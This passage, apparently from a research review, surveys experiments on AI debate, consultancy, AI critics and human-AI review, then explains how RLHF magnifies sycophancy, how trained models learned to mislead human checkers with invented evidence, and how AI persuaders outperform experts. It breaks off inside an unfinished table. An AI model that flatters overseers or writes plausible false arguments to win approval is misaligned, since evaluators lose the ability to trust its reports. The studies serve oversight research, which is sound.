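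A judge who says "fifty-fifty" at the start and hears no arguments scores −1. Judges did better than that on average only in human debates, where they scored −0.89. They averaged −1.24 in human consultancies, −1.20 in AI debates and −1.16 in AI consultancies.

Michael and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for extra rounds, but for human consultancies the penalty explains only part of it. These consultancies lasted four rounds on average, so the penalty averaged at most 0.20, and without it the score would still have been about −1.04. A judge who was right 74 percent of the time and always reported 74 percent confidence would have scored −0.83 before the penalty. The actual judges did worse because they were sometimes very confident and wrong.

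Human debates took 2.7 rounds on average, so consultancies were both longer and less accurate. The extra rounds did not necessarily reduce accuracy, because judges probably keep going when they are unsure. Some judges seem to have stopped too soon. Of the roughly 24 human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, a quarter had lasted only one round. In another 8 percent, the judge changed sides and ended the debate before anyone could respond to the new reasoning.

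Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both situations. That would take little effort, and it seems sensible for a manager who has just switched from blaming the update to blaming the disk. But it would also help to know how many *correct* verdicts came after a single round, because if a quarter of those did too, stopping early made no difference.

### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

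People judging a debate about an unfamiliar story have no reason to favour either answer, but people judging a controversial claim often already have a view. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block germs less well than surgical masks. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. Each participant judged several claims, which produced 448 debates and 448 consultancies in total.

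| Judges' general view | Debate: right before → after | Consultancy: right before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream judges and sceptics by about seven percentage points. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, so debate's final lead over consultancy was 15 points among mainstream judges but only 5 among sceptics. The 5-point lead could easily be due to chance. The difference between the groups is also uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.13) when Rahman and colleagues allowed for the fact that each person judged several claims.

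Before hearing any argument, sceptics were right almost as often as people with mainstream views, so their general opinions evidently caused few errors on these claims. The experiment shows that debate can help people who have opinions, but it is a weak test of whether debate can correct mistakes that those opinions cause. The results also cover only COVID-19, because Rahman and colleagues tested their climate claims only on LLM judges.

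The consultancies show how easily a lone adviser can mislead. Judges who were right at first were still right only 49 percent of the time after a consultant argued for the wrong answer. The figure was 40 percent for mainstream judges and 61 percent for sceptics. Perhaps the sceptics were more used to distrusting an authoritative source, though the experiment didn't test this.

### Judges with mistaken beliefs about science

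Carro and colleagues set a harder test, in which many judges started with a relevant false belief. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten subjects in science and technology, such as quantum computers and images of black holes. Participants first said which of two general statements they believed, for example that people have built reliable supersonic aircraft or that they haven't. They then chose between two more specific statements. One such pair said either that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it funded research into them and later gave up.

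Claude Opus 4.5 then argued both sides for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. The debater with the false statement also had to defend the false general belief. In the supersonic debate, it argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," while its opponent pointed to Concorde. Without the requirement to defend the general belief, it might have admitted that Concorde existed and lied only about American policy. The requirement may therefore have made the lies easier to refute, and judges might do worse against a debater without it.

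Each participant judged one debate or consultancy, and some then discussed the question with others:

| What people did | People | Right at first | Right after debate or consultancy | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Read a debate, then talked to other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
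| Read a debate, then talked to two LLMs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general subject. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. Carro and colleagues report 507 participants in total, but their numbers for the five conditions add up to 493.

The main result is that accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent among people who only read a debate. The rise was statistically significant even after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.028). Among the 45 people in this group who held the false general belief, accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent, a large improvement, but they were still wrong more often than right.

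The rise may also overstate the effect, because the group started unusually low. Guessing between two answers gives 50 percent, so if the debate had only unsettled people and made them guess again, a group that began at 41 percent would have improved by about nine points without learning anything.

The changes of mind suggest that the debates did more than make people guess again. In debates, 19 of the 54 people who were wrong at first switched to the right answer (35 percent), while 4 of the 38 who were right at first switched to the wrong one (11 percent). If people had merely been guessing again, the two rates should have been similar. They were similar in consultancy, where 41 percent of wrong answers became right and 44 percent of right answers became wrong. Some people who began with the right answer may have known it, which would have made them less likely to switch in a debate, but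 the same would apply to consultancy.

The other two groups that read debates provide a further check, since they had done the same thing up to that point and only talked to anyone afterwards. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, compared with 16 for the first group, which indicates how much luck affects results in groups of around 100 people. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 percent. 
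Overall, 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 to the wrong one, which by a rough calculation would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. About ten points is therefore a better estimate of the improvement than sixteen, and the evidence that debate helped at all is stronger than the main result suggests.

The evidence that debate beat consultancy is much weaker. Carro and colleagues tested whether human judges' accuracy improved from its starting point under each method. The improvement was significant under one method and the change was not significant under the other, but this doesn't prove that the two methods differ. Final accuracy was 57.6 percent with debate and 48.8 percent with consultancy. With groups of 92 and 80 people, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 24 percentage points in debate's favour to 6 in consultancy's.

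Debate looks better if we compare gains in accuracy instead, but the two groups had different starting accuracies. Among participants with the false general belief, 20 percent were right before a debate and 37.5 percent before a consultancy. Only 32 of these participants were in the consultancy group, so one person changing sides moves their accuracy by about three points.

### Voting and discussion

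In theory, a jury should correct some of a single judge's mistakes. To test this, Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate and, after the fact, formed 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent afterwards. Weighting each vote by the voter's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8 and 65.3 percent.

Most of that improvement comes from the debate rather than from voting. Individuals who had read a debate were right about 59 percent of the time, and the formula for three independent voters gives

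0.59³ + 3 × 0.59² × 0.41 ≈ 0.63

so the majority did about as well as one would expect and improved on a single judge by about four points. Weighting by confidence added less than three points, which amounts to 47 groups instead of 45. With only 72 groups, that is no reason to prefer weighted voting. The groups also never met, so the result applies to polling separate judges and not to a panel that confers.

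Panels that did confer showed no clear gain in accuracy. In the human discussions, two to four people talked for three to ten minutes while a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Six people switched to the right answer and seven to the wrong one, but average confidence still rose from 66 to 71 on a scale of 0 to 100. In the mixed discussions, the two LLMs argued for opposite sides. People's accuracy rose by three points, which could easily be chance, and their confidence rose by five.

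Discussion can lead judges away from the right answer, as an experiment with LLM judges showed. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of the same model and gave some of the copies false beliefs. The judge in the minority tended to give in to the other two. Minority judges given the true belief abandoned the right answer in 26 percent of cases, while those given the false belief switched to it in 18 percent. Requiring the panel to agree reduced accuracy from 49 to 44 percent.

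Panels of seven that mixed different models improved from 58 to 64 percent through discussion. The models in these panels also played people who differed in religion, gender, politics and other traits, so the improvement may not be due to the mix of models. The safest approach for the company with several managers is to collect their verdicts separately before they talk. Discussion may still turn up new facts, but a vote taken afterwards will partly reflect which managers gave in to the others.

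### Confident and doubtful verdicts

A company can act on the confident verdicts and investigate the others further, as happens in the outage loop when the manager is undecided. This works only if confident judges are right more often than unsure ones.

In the debates Khan and colleagues ran in which judges asked no questions, judges were at least 75 percent confident on 65 percent of the questions, and they were right on 94 percent of those. Discarding the less confident verdicts meant losing many correct ones, because they must have been right about 77 percent of the time. These judges tended to be underconfident.

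Carro and colleagues got less from the same approach. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61.3 to 75.0 percent, but left 27.6 percent of cases. That is about 60 verdicts, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 63 to 84 percent. The discarded verdicts were right about 56 percent of the time, little better than guessing, so the company would lose less by ignoring them. Even the confident verdicts were less accurate than the average verdict in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, where debaters could quote from the story.

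Judges tend to be overconfident when they are nearly certain. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, verdicts given with at least 95 percent confidence were right only 88 percent of the time, although judges below 90 percent tended to be underconfident. Rahman and colleagues also found overconfidence, especially above 80 percent. They scored judges' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and always saying 50 percent gives 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they did worse than if they had always said 50 percent.

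In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, consultancy, in which the judge talks with one adviser, raised average confidence from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. Debate raised confidence less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy went up. A confidence cut-off that works after a debate may therefore let through many wrong verdicts after a persuasive consultancy.

Another option is to make abstaining more attractive. In their two-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues changed the bonuses, raising the confidence below which abstaining paid better than answering from 60 to 75 percent. Among judges who had read the arguments and replies, abstentions rose from 7 to 22 percent, and accuracy on the remaining questions rose from 78 to 83 percent. Judges had rarely abstained under the old bonuses, partly because some disliked looking indecisive or thought their job was to pick a side. Researchers who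 want judges to abstain when unsure may have to tell them explicitly that abstaining is welcome.

### Without hidden information, and with LLM judges

Debate also helps LLM judges when the debaters have a text that the judge lacks. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo judges were 76 percent accurate with debate, 54 percent with consultancy and 48 percent with no help.

Debate mostly stops helping when the judge can see all the information the debaters have. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments with LLM judges, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Carro and colleagues reported that debate could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

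Carro and colleagues had mixed results with their own LLM judges, which had probably seen the relevant facts in training. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85 percent of the time without help and 79 percent with debate, though the drop was not statistically significant. GPT-5.2 also started at 85 percent, but improved to 90 percent with debate. A judge that already knows most of the answers has little to gain from a debate and can still be persuaded to change a correct answer. The human participants knew much less about these subjects, which may be why they gained more.

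The same would apply to people with relevant expertise. A debate about the outage might help the manager but not a senior engineer who has already read the records.

### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

Much of the case for debate is that it outperforms consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case. A real adviser would usually recommend the answer it believed, so the comparison may make debate look better than it is.

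The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. In the human consultancies run by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 60 percent of the time when the consultant lied. Their overall accuracy was 74 percent, so they must have been right about 88 percent of the time when the consultant was honest, if the two were equally common. Suppose that the consultant is honest in a share *h* of cases and judges behave as before. Consultancy then matches the 84 percent accuracy of debate when

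0.60 + 0.28*h* = 0.84

which gives *h* ≈ 0.86. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges were right 84 percent of the time with a correct consultant and 37 percent with an incorrect one. By the same method, consultancy would match debate once the consultant was right about 70 percent of the time.

So an adviser who is right nine times out of ten would probably serve the manager at least as well as a debate. Judges who knew this record would trust the adviser more, which would help them except when the adviser was wrong. But the manager has to know the record, and debate is meant for cases where nobody can check how often the adviser is right. In those cases, a comparison that assumes an honest adviser would make consultancy look better than it is.

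Comparing debate with no help avoids this difficulty. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, judges who couldn't see the story were right 60 percent of the time without help and 88 percent with debate. The gains were smaller for claims about COVID-19 (about seven points) and science and technology (ten), where judges had no hidden text to learn about and couldn't fully check what the debaters told them. Parrish and colleagues found no gain when judges already had the story and the key excerpts. This suggests that debate helps most when it gives judges evidence they lack and can trust, though the experiments also differed in their judges, debaters and questions.

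In all of these experiments, the judge chose between two answers, one of which was right, so the results don't show how debate affects a judge's choice when both answers are wrong.

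## Experiments in which critics help the judge

A debate needs two answers and somebody to argue for each, but a judge with a critic can start from a single answer and a list of its alleged flaws. If the engineers have come up with only the disk explanation, the manager can still ask a critic what is wrong with it. And if every explanation so far is false, a good critic can point out flaws in all of them.

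A critic can miss a real flaw or invent one that isn't there. In the outage loop, a missed flaw leaves a wrong explanation in place, and an invented one can remove a right one. Suppose the disk explanation is right and the update explanation is wrong. A critic examines both, finds a real flaw in the wrong one with probability *h*, and invents a flaw in the right one with probability *f*. A manager who can't check the criticism picks whichever explanation has no reported flaw, and tosses a coin if both or neither has one. The manager is then right with probability

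½ + (*h* − *f*)/2

With *h* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.3, that is 65 percent. A more zealous critic might find 80 percent of the real flaws but also invent flaws in half of the right explanations, and the manager would still be right 65 percent of the time. For this manager, an extra invented flaw does as much harm as an extra missed one. A manager who can check each criticism on a dashboard is better off with the zealous critic, because the invented flaws only waste time.

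### Critics of summaries and code

In the experiment by Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, people listed every flaw they could find in a summary of some aspect of a text. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight criticisms written by an AI model. Those who saw the criticisms found about 50 percent more flaws.

A longer list of flaws isn't necessarily a better one, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a planted flaw. Judges found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with the AI's help and 27 percent without. The writers of these summaries then checked the judges' other criticisms. They considered a similar share of all the criticisms valid, 71 percent with help and 73 percent without, but judges with help made more criticisms, both valid and invalid. They averaged 0.96 valid criticisms per summary instead of 0.62, which implies about 0.39 invalid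 ones instead of 0.23. This helps somebody compiling a list of possible flaws, but it is less clear that it helps somebody who has to choose between two summaries.

Saunders and colleagues had started with such choices. Criticisms written by people made judges' comparisons more accurate, but the gain from AI-written criticisms was small enough to be due to chance, and the team dropped the set-up because it took too much labelling. The results may understate the benefit, because judges were scored against the combined verdict of five people who had worked without help. A judge who took into account a flaw that all five had missed would have been marked down for it.

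*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* describes a later OpenAI critic, CriticGPT, which reviewed computer programs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into AI-written code and described each one, so the researchers knew of at least one real flaw in every program. Human reviewers with a median of five years' experience in the programming language spent around fifty minutes on each program and still caught far fewer of these bugs than CriticGPT. But CriticGPT reported more imaginary bugs and more trivial complaints than people did. Longer reviews included more real bugs but also more imaginary ones.

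The researchers also let people start from CriticGPT's comments and edit them. On a set of naturally occurring bugs, the resulting reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer imaginary bugs, though more than reviews by people alone. People often deleted comments and less often added any, so they helped mainly by removing bad criticism. Raters preferred CriticGPT's reviews to purely human ones 63 percent of the time, and preferred the joint reviews to purely human ones 60 percent of the time, so adding a person did not improve CriticGPT's reviews by this measure.

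In another test, people had twenty minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running either. Criticisms of both programs from an early version of the critic did not significantly improve their choices. The researchers suspect this was because they had sampled a great many attempts to find wrong programs that looked right, but had given the critic only one try at each program. Training a model to produce convincing answers may create the same imbalance. In both OpenAI studies, AI critics clearly helped people find flaws but did not reliably help them choose between two answers.

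### Newer critics

Critics have improved since. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated individual criticisms of papers from Nature-family journals. They judged 60.0 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, highly significant and backed by enough evidence, compared with 48.2 percent of those by the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers' criticisms were correct less often than the top-rated human reviewer's, but they more often concerned something important.

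People also like AI criticism. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference in which survey respondents preferred AI-written reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) reports that an AI model reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI and that over 80 percent of developers' reactions are positive. Neither result measures accuracy, since a reader who can't tell an invented flaw from a real one may welcome both. The old trade-off also persists, because according to the talk, GPT-5 finds more of the real problems when told to list every possible one, but more of what it lists is wrong.

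The evidence on explanations in particular is more limited. *ExCritique* (2026) presents a tool for checking AI-written explanations. Participants found a larger number of problematic examples with it than with a simpler tool. This result, too, is about finding flaws rather than choosing the better explanation.

Giving every judge the same critic can also make their mistakes less independent. In a very small study, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper after reading the same AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are too few to show that the critique caused the closer agreement, but even if it did, that agreement would not be evidence that the judges were right. Managers who all read the same list of flaws, for example, may all miss a flaw that isn't on it.

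### Critiques of critiques

If the judge can't tell whether a criticism is sound, someone else could criticise the criticism. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether each added level of criticism makes the judge's job easier. One person answers a multiple-choice question and explains their answer. A second reads two such answers and writes a critique that ends with their own choice of answer. A third reads both answers and two such critiques, then also chooses. The researchers can therefore mark an answer at every level.

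They recruited 32 graduates and used 64 questions for each of five tasks. The figures run from answering the question, to judging answers, to judging critiques:

| Task | Accuracy | Minutes | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49 → 58 → 61% | 18.4 → 17.0 → 15.8 | 3.1 → 3.3 → 3.5 |
| Mathematics | 66 → 83 → 91% | 14.6 → 14.6 → 15.5 | 3.2 → 3.9 → 4.0 |
| Chinese reading | 72 → 79 → 84% | 17.8 → 13.9 → 10.3 | 3.8 → 4.0 → 4.1 |
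| Figure puzzles | 65 → 75 → 80% | 16.7 → 16.0 → 15.0 | 3.9 → 4.2 → 4.3 |
| Civil service exam | 70 → 84 → 86% | 16.3 → 15.5 → 12.6 | 3.8 → 4.0 → 4.0 |

On English and mathematics they added one more level, and accuracy rose again, to 67 and 94 percent.

Wen and colleagues conclude that judging a critique is easier than judging an answer. But the people judging critiques could see the question, both answers and both critiques. They would probably have done better than the people judging answers even if critiques were no easier to judge, because they had more of other people's work to draw on.

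To control for effort, the researchers compared a verdict on two critiques, which takes five pieces of work, with a majority vote that took a similar amount of lower-level work. Compared with votes among people who judged answers, judging critiques was more accurate by 0.2 percentage points for English, 4.0 for mathematics, 2.6 for the puzzles and 1.0 for the civil service exam, and no more accurate for Chinese. The average advantage is 1.6 points, or one question out of 64. So once effort is equal, there is very little evidence that the extra level makes people more accurate.

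The times support the claim somewhat more, since judging critiques was quicker than judging answers in four of the five tasks. However, these times cover only the last person's work, and the whole chain took about 87 minutes for an English question. People may also have finished quickly and felt more confident because the two critiques agreed, even though both could have been wrong.

Next, the same people judged the work of two AI models on harder questions. The figures in brackets are the accuracy of the AI work they were judging:

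| Questions and model | People answering alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 53% (46%) | 56% (48%) | 55% (51%) |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 69% (63%) | 70% (62%) | 66% (64%) |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% (52%) | 67% (62%) | 64% (65%) |
| English, larger model | 34% | 67% (66%) | 64% (66%) | 72% (68%) |

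People were more accurate than the AI work they were judging in ten of the twelve comparisons, but their accuracy didn't rise steadily from level to level. In three of the four rows, the last level was worse than the one before, and in the fourth, judging critiques was worse than judging answers. These drops were only one to three questions out of 64, so they could easily be chance. Answering alone took 22 to 23 minutes, while judging took 15 to 25, with no steady fall from level to level. Confidence rose from 2.2 to between 2.6 and 3.6 on mathematics and from 3.2 to between 3.8 and 3.9 on English, but stopped rising after people had judged critiques.

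The choice of questions probably helped the judges. Wen and colleagues dropped every question that a model always got right or always got wrong, so the two AI answers must often have disagreed, which warned the judge that at least one was wrong. But a model with a systematic error gives the same wrong answer twice, and the critiques that follow may never correct it. When an LLM judge, Qwen2.5 14B, compared two answers, it was right 98 percent of the time if both were right, 56 percent if one was, and 1 percent if neither was.

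### When judges know the AI is usually right

Most debate experiments make the adviser wrong half the time, so judges have no reason to trust it. In practice, people tend to use AI systems that are usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told their judges that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Each question had two possible answers and came from contract law, evidence law, surgery or translation into Lojban, an invented language. The AI was right on 75 percent of them.

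In the first experiment, 192 people chatted with a language model before answering. Half started the conversation right away and were right 69 percent of the time, significantly less often than if they had accepted the model's answer every time. The other half first read AI-written arguments for both answers and were right 73 percent of the time. The two-sided arguments helped specifically when the model was wrong, but people who read them still did no better than if they had always accepted its answer.

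The second experiment gave judges much more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers saw the AI's answers to 48 questions and did about twenty minutes of online research on each, or about 16 hours in total. Half of the freelancers also got a list of AI-written questions to investigate, meant to expose any mistake in the AI's answer. Those with the list were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those without it. Both groups would have scored 75 percent without doing any research.

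The lists were part of the problem. In the study's 2026 conference version, experts reviewed the lists for questions the AI had got wrong and thought only 39 percent of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Among suggestions the AI had marked as high priority, the figure was still only 55 percent. Following a bad suggestion takes time, and finding nothing wrong can then feel like confirmation.

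People became more confident in the AI's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. One wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Some of this is reasonable. Suppose research turns up nothing against the AI's answer 90 percent of the time when the answer is right and 60 percent of the time when it is wrong. A judge who starts out 75 percent sure should become 82 percent sure after finding nothing, and drop to 43 percent after finding a problem. Average confidence in the wrong answers should then fall from 75 to about 66 percent, but in the experiment it rose. Judges therefore seem to have given too much weight to finding nothing, or too little to the problems they did find. They were still somewhat critical, since their confidence rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right. But every judge got the same description of the AI, so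 the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from knowing its record. Researchers could test that by telling some judges that the same AI was right only half the time.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful result from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. On general-knowledge questions, conversations averaged 4.5 human turns when the final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong, and people did best when they didn't talk to the model. They may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This isn't certain, because harder questions would also produce longer conversations and more mistakes. But if a person knows 20 percent of the answers and a model is right on 75 percent of the others, this strategy scores 80 percent without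 the person ever detecting a mistake. The advantage disappears once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

### When a human verdict adds accuracy

A person who reviews an AI's choice between two answers adds accuracy by overruling wrong answers and removes it by overruling right ones. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and the person overrules a share *c* of its wrong answers and a share *o* of its right ones, accuracy changes by

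(1 − *a*)*c* − *a* × *o*

If an AI is right 75 percent of the time, a person who overrules it improves accuracy only if they are more than three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, they must be more than nineteen times as likely. Suppose the manager's AI diagnoses outages with 95 percent accuracy. If the manager catches half its mistakes but also rejects one in twenty of its correct diagnoses, accuracy falls to just under 93 percent, even though the manager can clearly spot mistakes.

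This may be why adding a person so often fails to help. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When the AI alone did better than the person alone, the pair usually did worse than the AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which AI help improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

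However, a person and an AI can do better together than either does alone. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied rulings against people who don't respond to a lawsuit. The AI alone did better than unassisted reviewers on every legal requirement they had to check, but reviewers who used it generally did better still. They caught most of its mistakes, though they accepted some they would have avoided on their own. Checking one specific requirement at a time is probably easier than deciding whether a whole diagnosis is right.

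Another approach is to ask people only about the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), an AI and human raters checked whether 1,918 AI-written sentences were accurate. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time and individual raters 75.1 percent. The researchers ran the AI up to 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 least certain sentences, about 15 percent of the total, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time and the raters' majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time. Using the majority vote for those sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7 to 89.3 percent.

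On the uncertain sentences, showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Showing them only the search results and quotations the AI had collected raised their accuracy from 71 to 79 percent when the AI was right and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. With this evidence and a majority vote, overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent. Practice may explain some of that accuracy, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. The researchers also chose the confidence cut-off using the sentences they tested it on, which makes the gains look a little larger than they would be on new sentences.

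On this evidence, the manager should ask the AI for the disk records before asking what it thinks happened. But the benefit may not last. In a later round, raters with more practice were right 82.7 percent of the time on the full set without help. Seeing the evidence no longer made a reliable difference on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate. Handing uncertain cases to the manager also depends on the AI being uncertain when it is wrong, because if it is confidently wrong about an outage, the manager never gets the case.

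## What happens when explanations are optimised to win

A judge's accuracy depends partly on who writes the explanations and what they gain by winning. The operations manager may choose accurately between explanations from engineers who write down what they believe. An AI system trained on the manager's verdicts learns to write explanations the manager will choose, so it may blame the last change even when no engineer would have.

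### How selection magnifies a small bias

Suppose the system can write either a true argument about an outage, based on the disk records, or a flattering one that agrees with the manager's suspicion that the update was to blame. When the manager compares the two, he or she picks the flattering argument 55 percent of the time. At first the system writes true arguments for 90 percent of outages and flattering ones for the other 10 percent.

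Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training does in cases like this. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) means training a system to score well on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. In their idealised version, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward:

new probability ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)

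The number β sets how hard training pushes for reward instead of keeping the system close to its original behaviour. If the rewards are Bradley–Terry strengths on a logarithmic scale, the odds of a flattering argument grow by a factor of (55/45)^β:

| Training pressure (β) | True arguments | Flattering arguments | Win rate against the untrained system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 55% | 45% | 52% |
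| 20 | 14% | 86% | 54% |
| 30 | 2% | 98% | 54% |

The last column counts two arguments of the same kind as an even split. A developer who looked only at win rates would see a slight improvement, even though the share of true arguments fell from 90 percent to 2 percent.

Training magnifies the manager's preference, whichever argument it favours. If the manager leaned towards the true argument by 55 to 45, training with a β of 10 would cut the share of flattering arguments to 1.5 percent. If the manager chose by tossing a coin, the mix would stay at 90 to 10 however hard the company trained.

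Developers can get a similar result without further training by having the system write several arguments and keeping the one with the highest reward. The manager preferred flattering arguments only 55 percent of the time, but the reward model may apply that preference every time by always scoring them slightly higher. If it does, and a tenth of the system's arguments are flattering, a system that writes 16 arguments will submit a flattering one 81 percent of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

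Shapira and colleagues also show that moderate optimisation will change a system little if it almost never flatters, because there are few flattering answers for training to reward. But under strong optimisation, a few flattering answers with extremely high scores can make the system flatter more, even if true answers score higher on average. They propose penalising agreement with the user's false belief just enough to stop it from increasing. This works for a bias the developers already know about.

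### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in people. They trained small language models to answer questions about stories from QuALITY and to write programs. Then 35 people checked the answers, with three minutes and access to the passage. Another 10 people, all students, checked the programs, with ten minutes and the option to run them.

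One reward model for the story questions came from Chatbot Arena votes and another from people's verdicts on similar answers. For programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, since reviewers in a pilot had written only two or three simple tests each. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it changed the verdicts:

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers that people approved | Mistaken verdicts |
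|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

In the second row, people did worse than a coin toss. The trained models invented more plausible evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the reviewers' own tests.

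Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined this experiment's code. Their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the training was far from ordinary, though researchers often cite the experiment as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. The stories were cut so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model never saw the story at all, so the system could learn only to sound right.

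When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, accuracy in the Chatbot Arena setting rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They reran only that setting and did not repeat the tests with people. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the LessWrong version of the critique, the original team replies that many companies also shorten inputs and that real judges often have no time to check a long document.

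The critique undermines the claim about ordinary training, but the people in the experiment did approve more wrong answers. The result probably applies best to questions that the system can't answer and the judge can't check. If the company trains its AI on outages whose records nobody kept, it will reward explanations for being plausible, whether or not they are true. If the records are available, the system can earn the reward by explaining the outage correctly.

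### AI persuaders against human experts

That experiment used small models from 2023. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared much stronger models with ordinary people and skilled persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Ordinary people moved the ratings 4.7 points more than a non-political chat did, professional canvassers 6.9, winners of a persuasion tournament 7.2, elite debaters 8.3 and the AI systems about 13.

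Debaters who then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying their own transcripts reached 9.7 points, which was not a reliable improvement. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from the number of checkable claims it makes, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though, because the coached debaters made only about five per conversation and still matched the slowed AI.

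The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). This is more worrying for anyone who relies on human judges, because a manager who reads 37 claims about an outage may not notice which are wrong.

After a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading helps little in the outage loop, because the manager acts on the verdict the same morning.

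The AI in these conversations had not been trained on listeners' reactions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with almost 77,000 participants that included models given extra training in persuasion. This training made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and prompting made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

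### Whether truth has an advantage

A change of opinion about policy isn't necessarily a mistake. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came closer to measuring accuracy by having AI argue for or against conspiracy theories, about nine in ten of which were false according to an automated fact-check. Each of 3,996 Americans named a theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for it or against it. The table shows how far their belief moved on a scale from 0 to 100:

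| AI system | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
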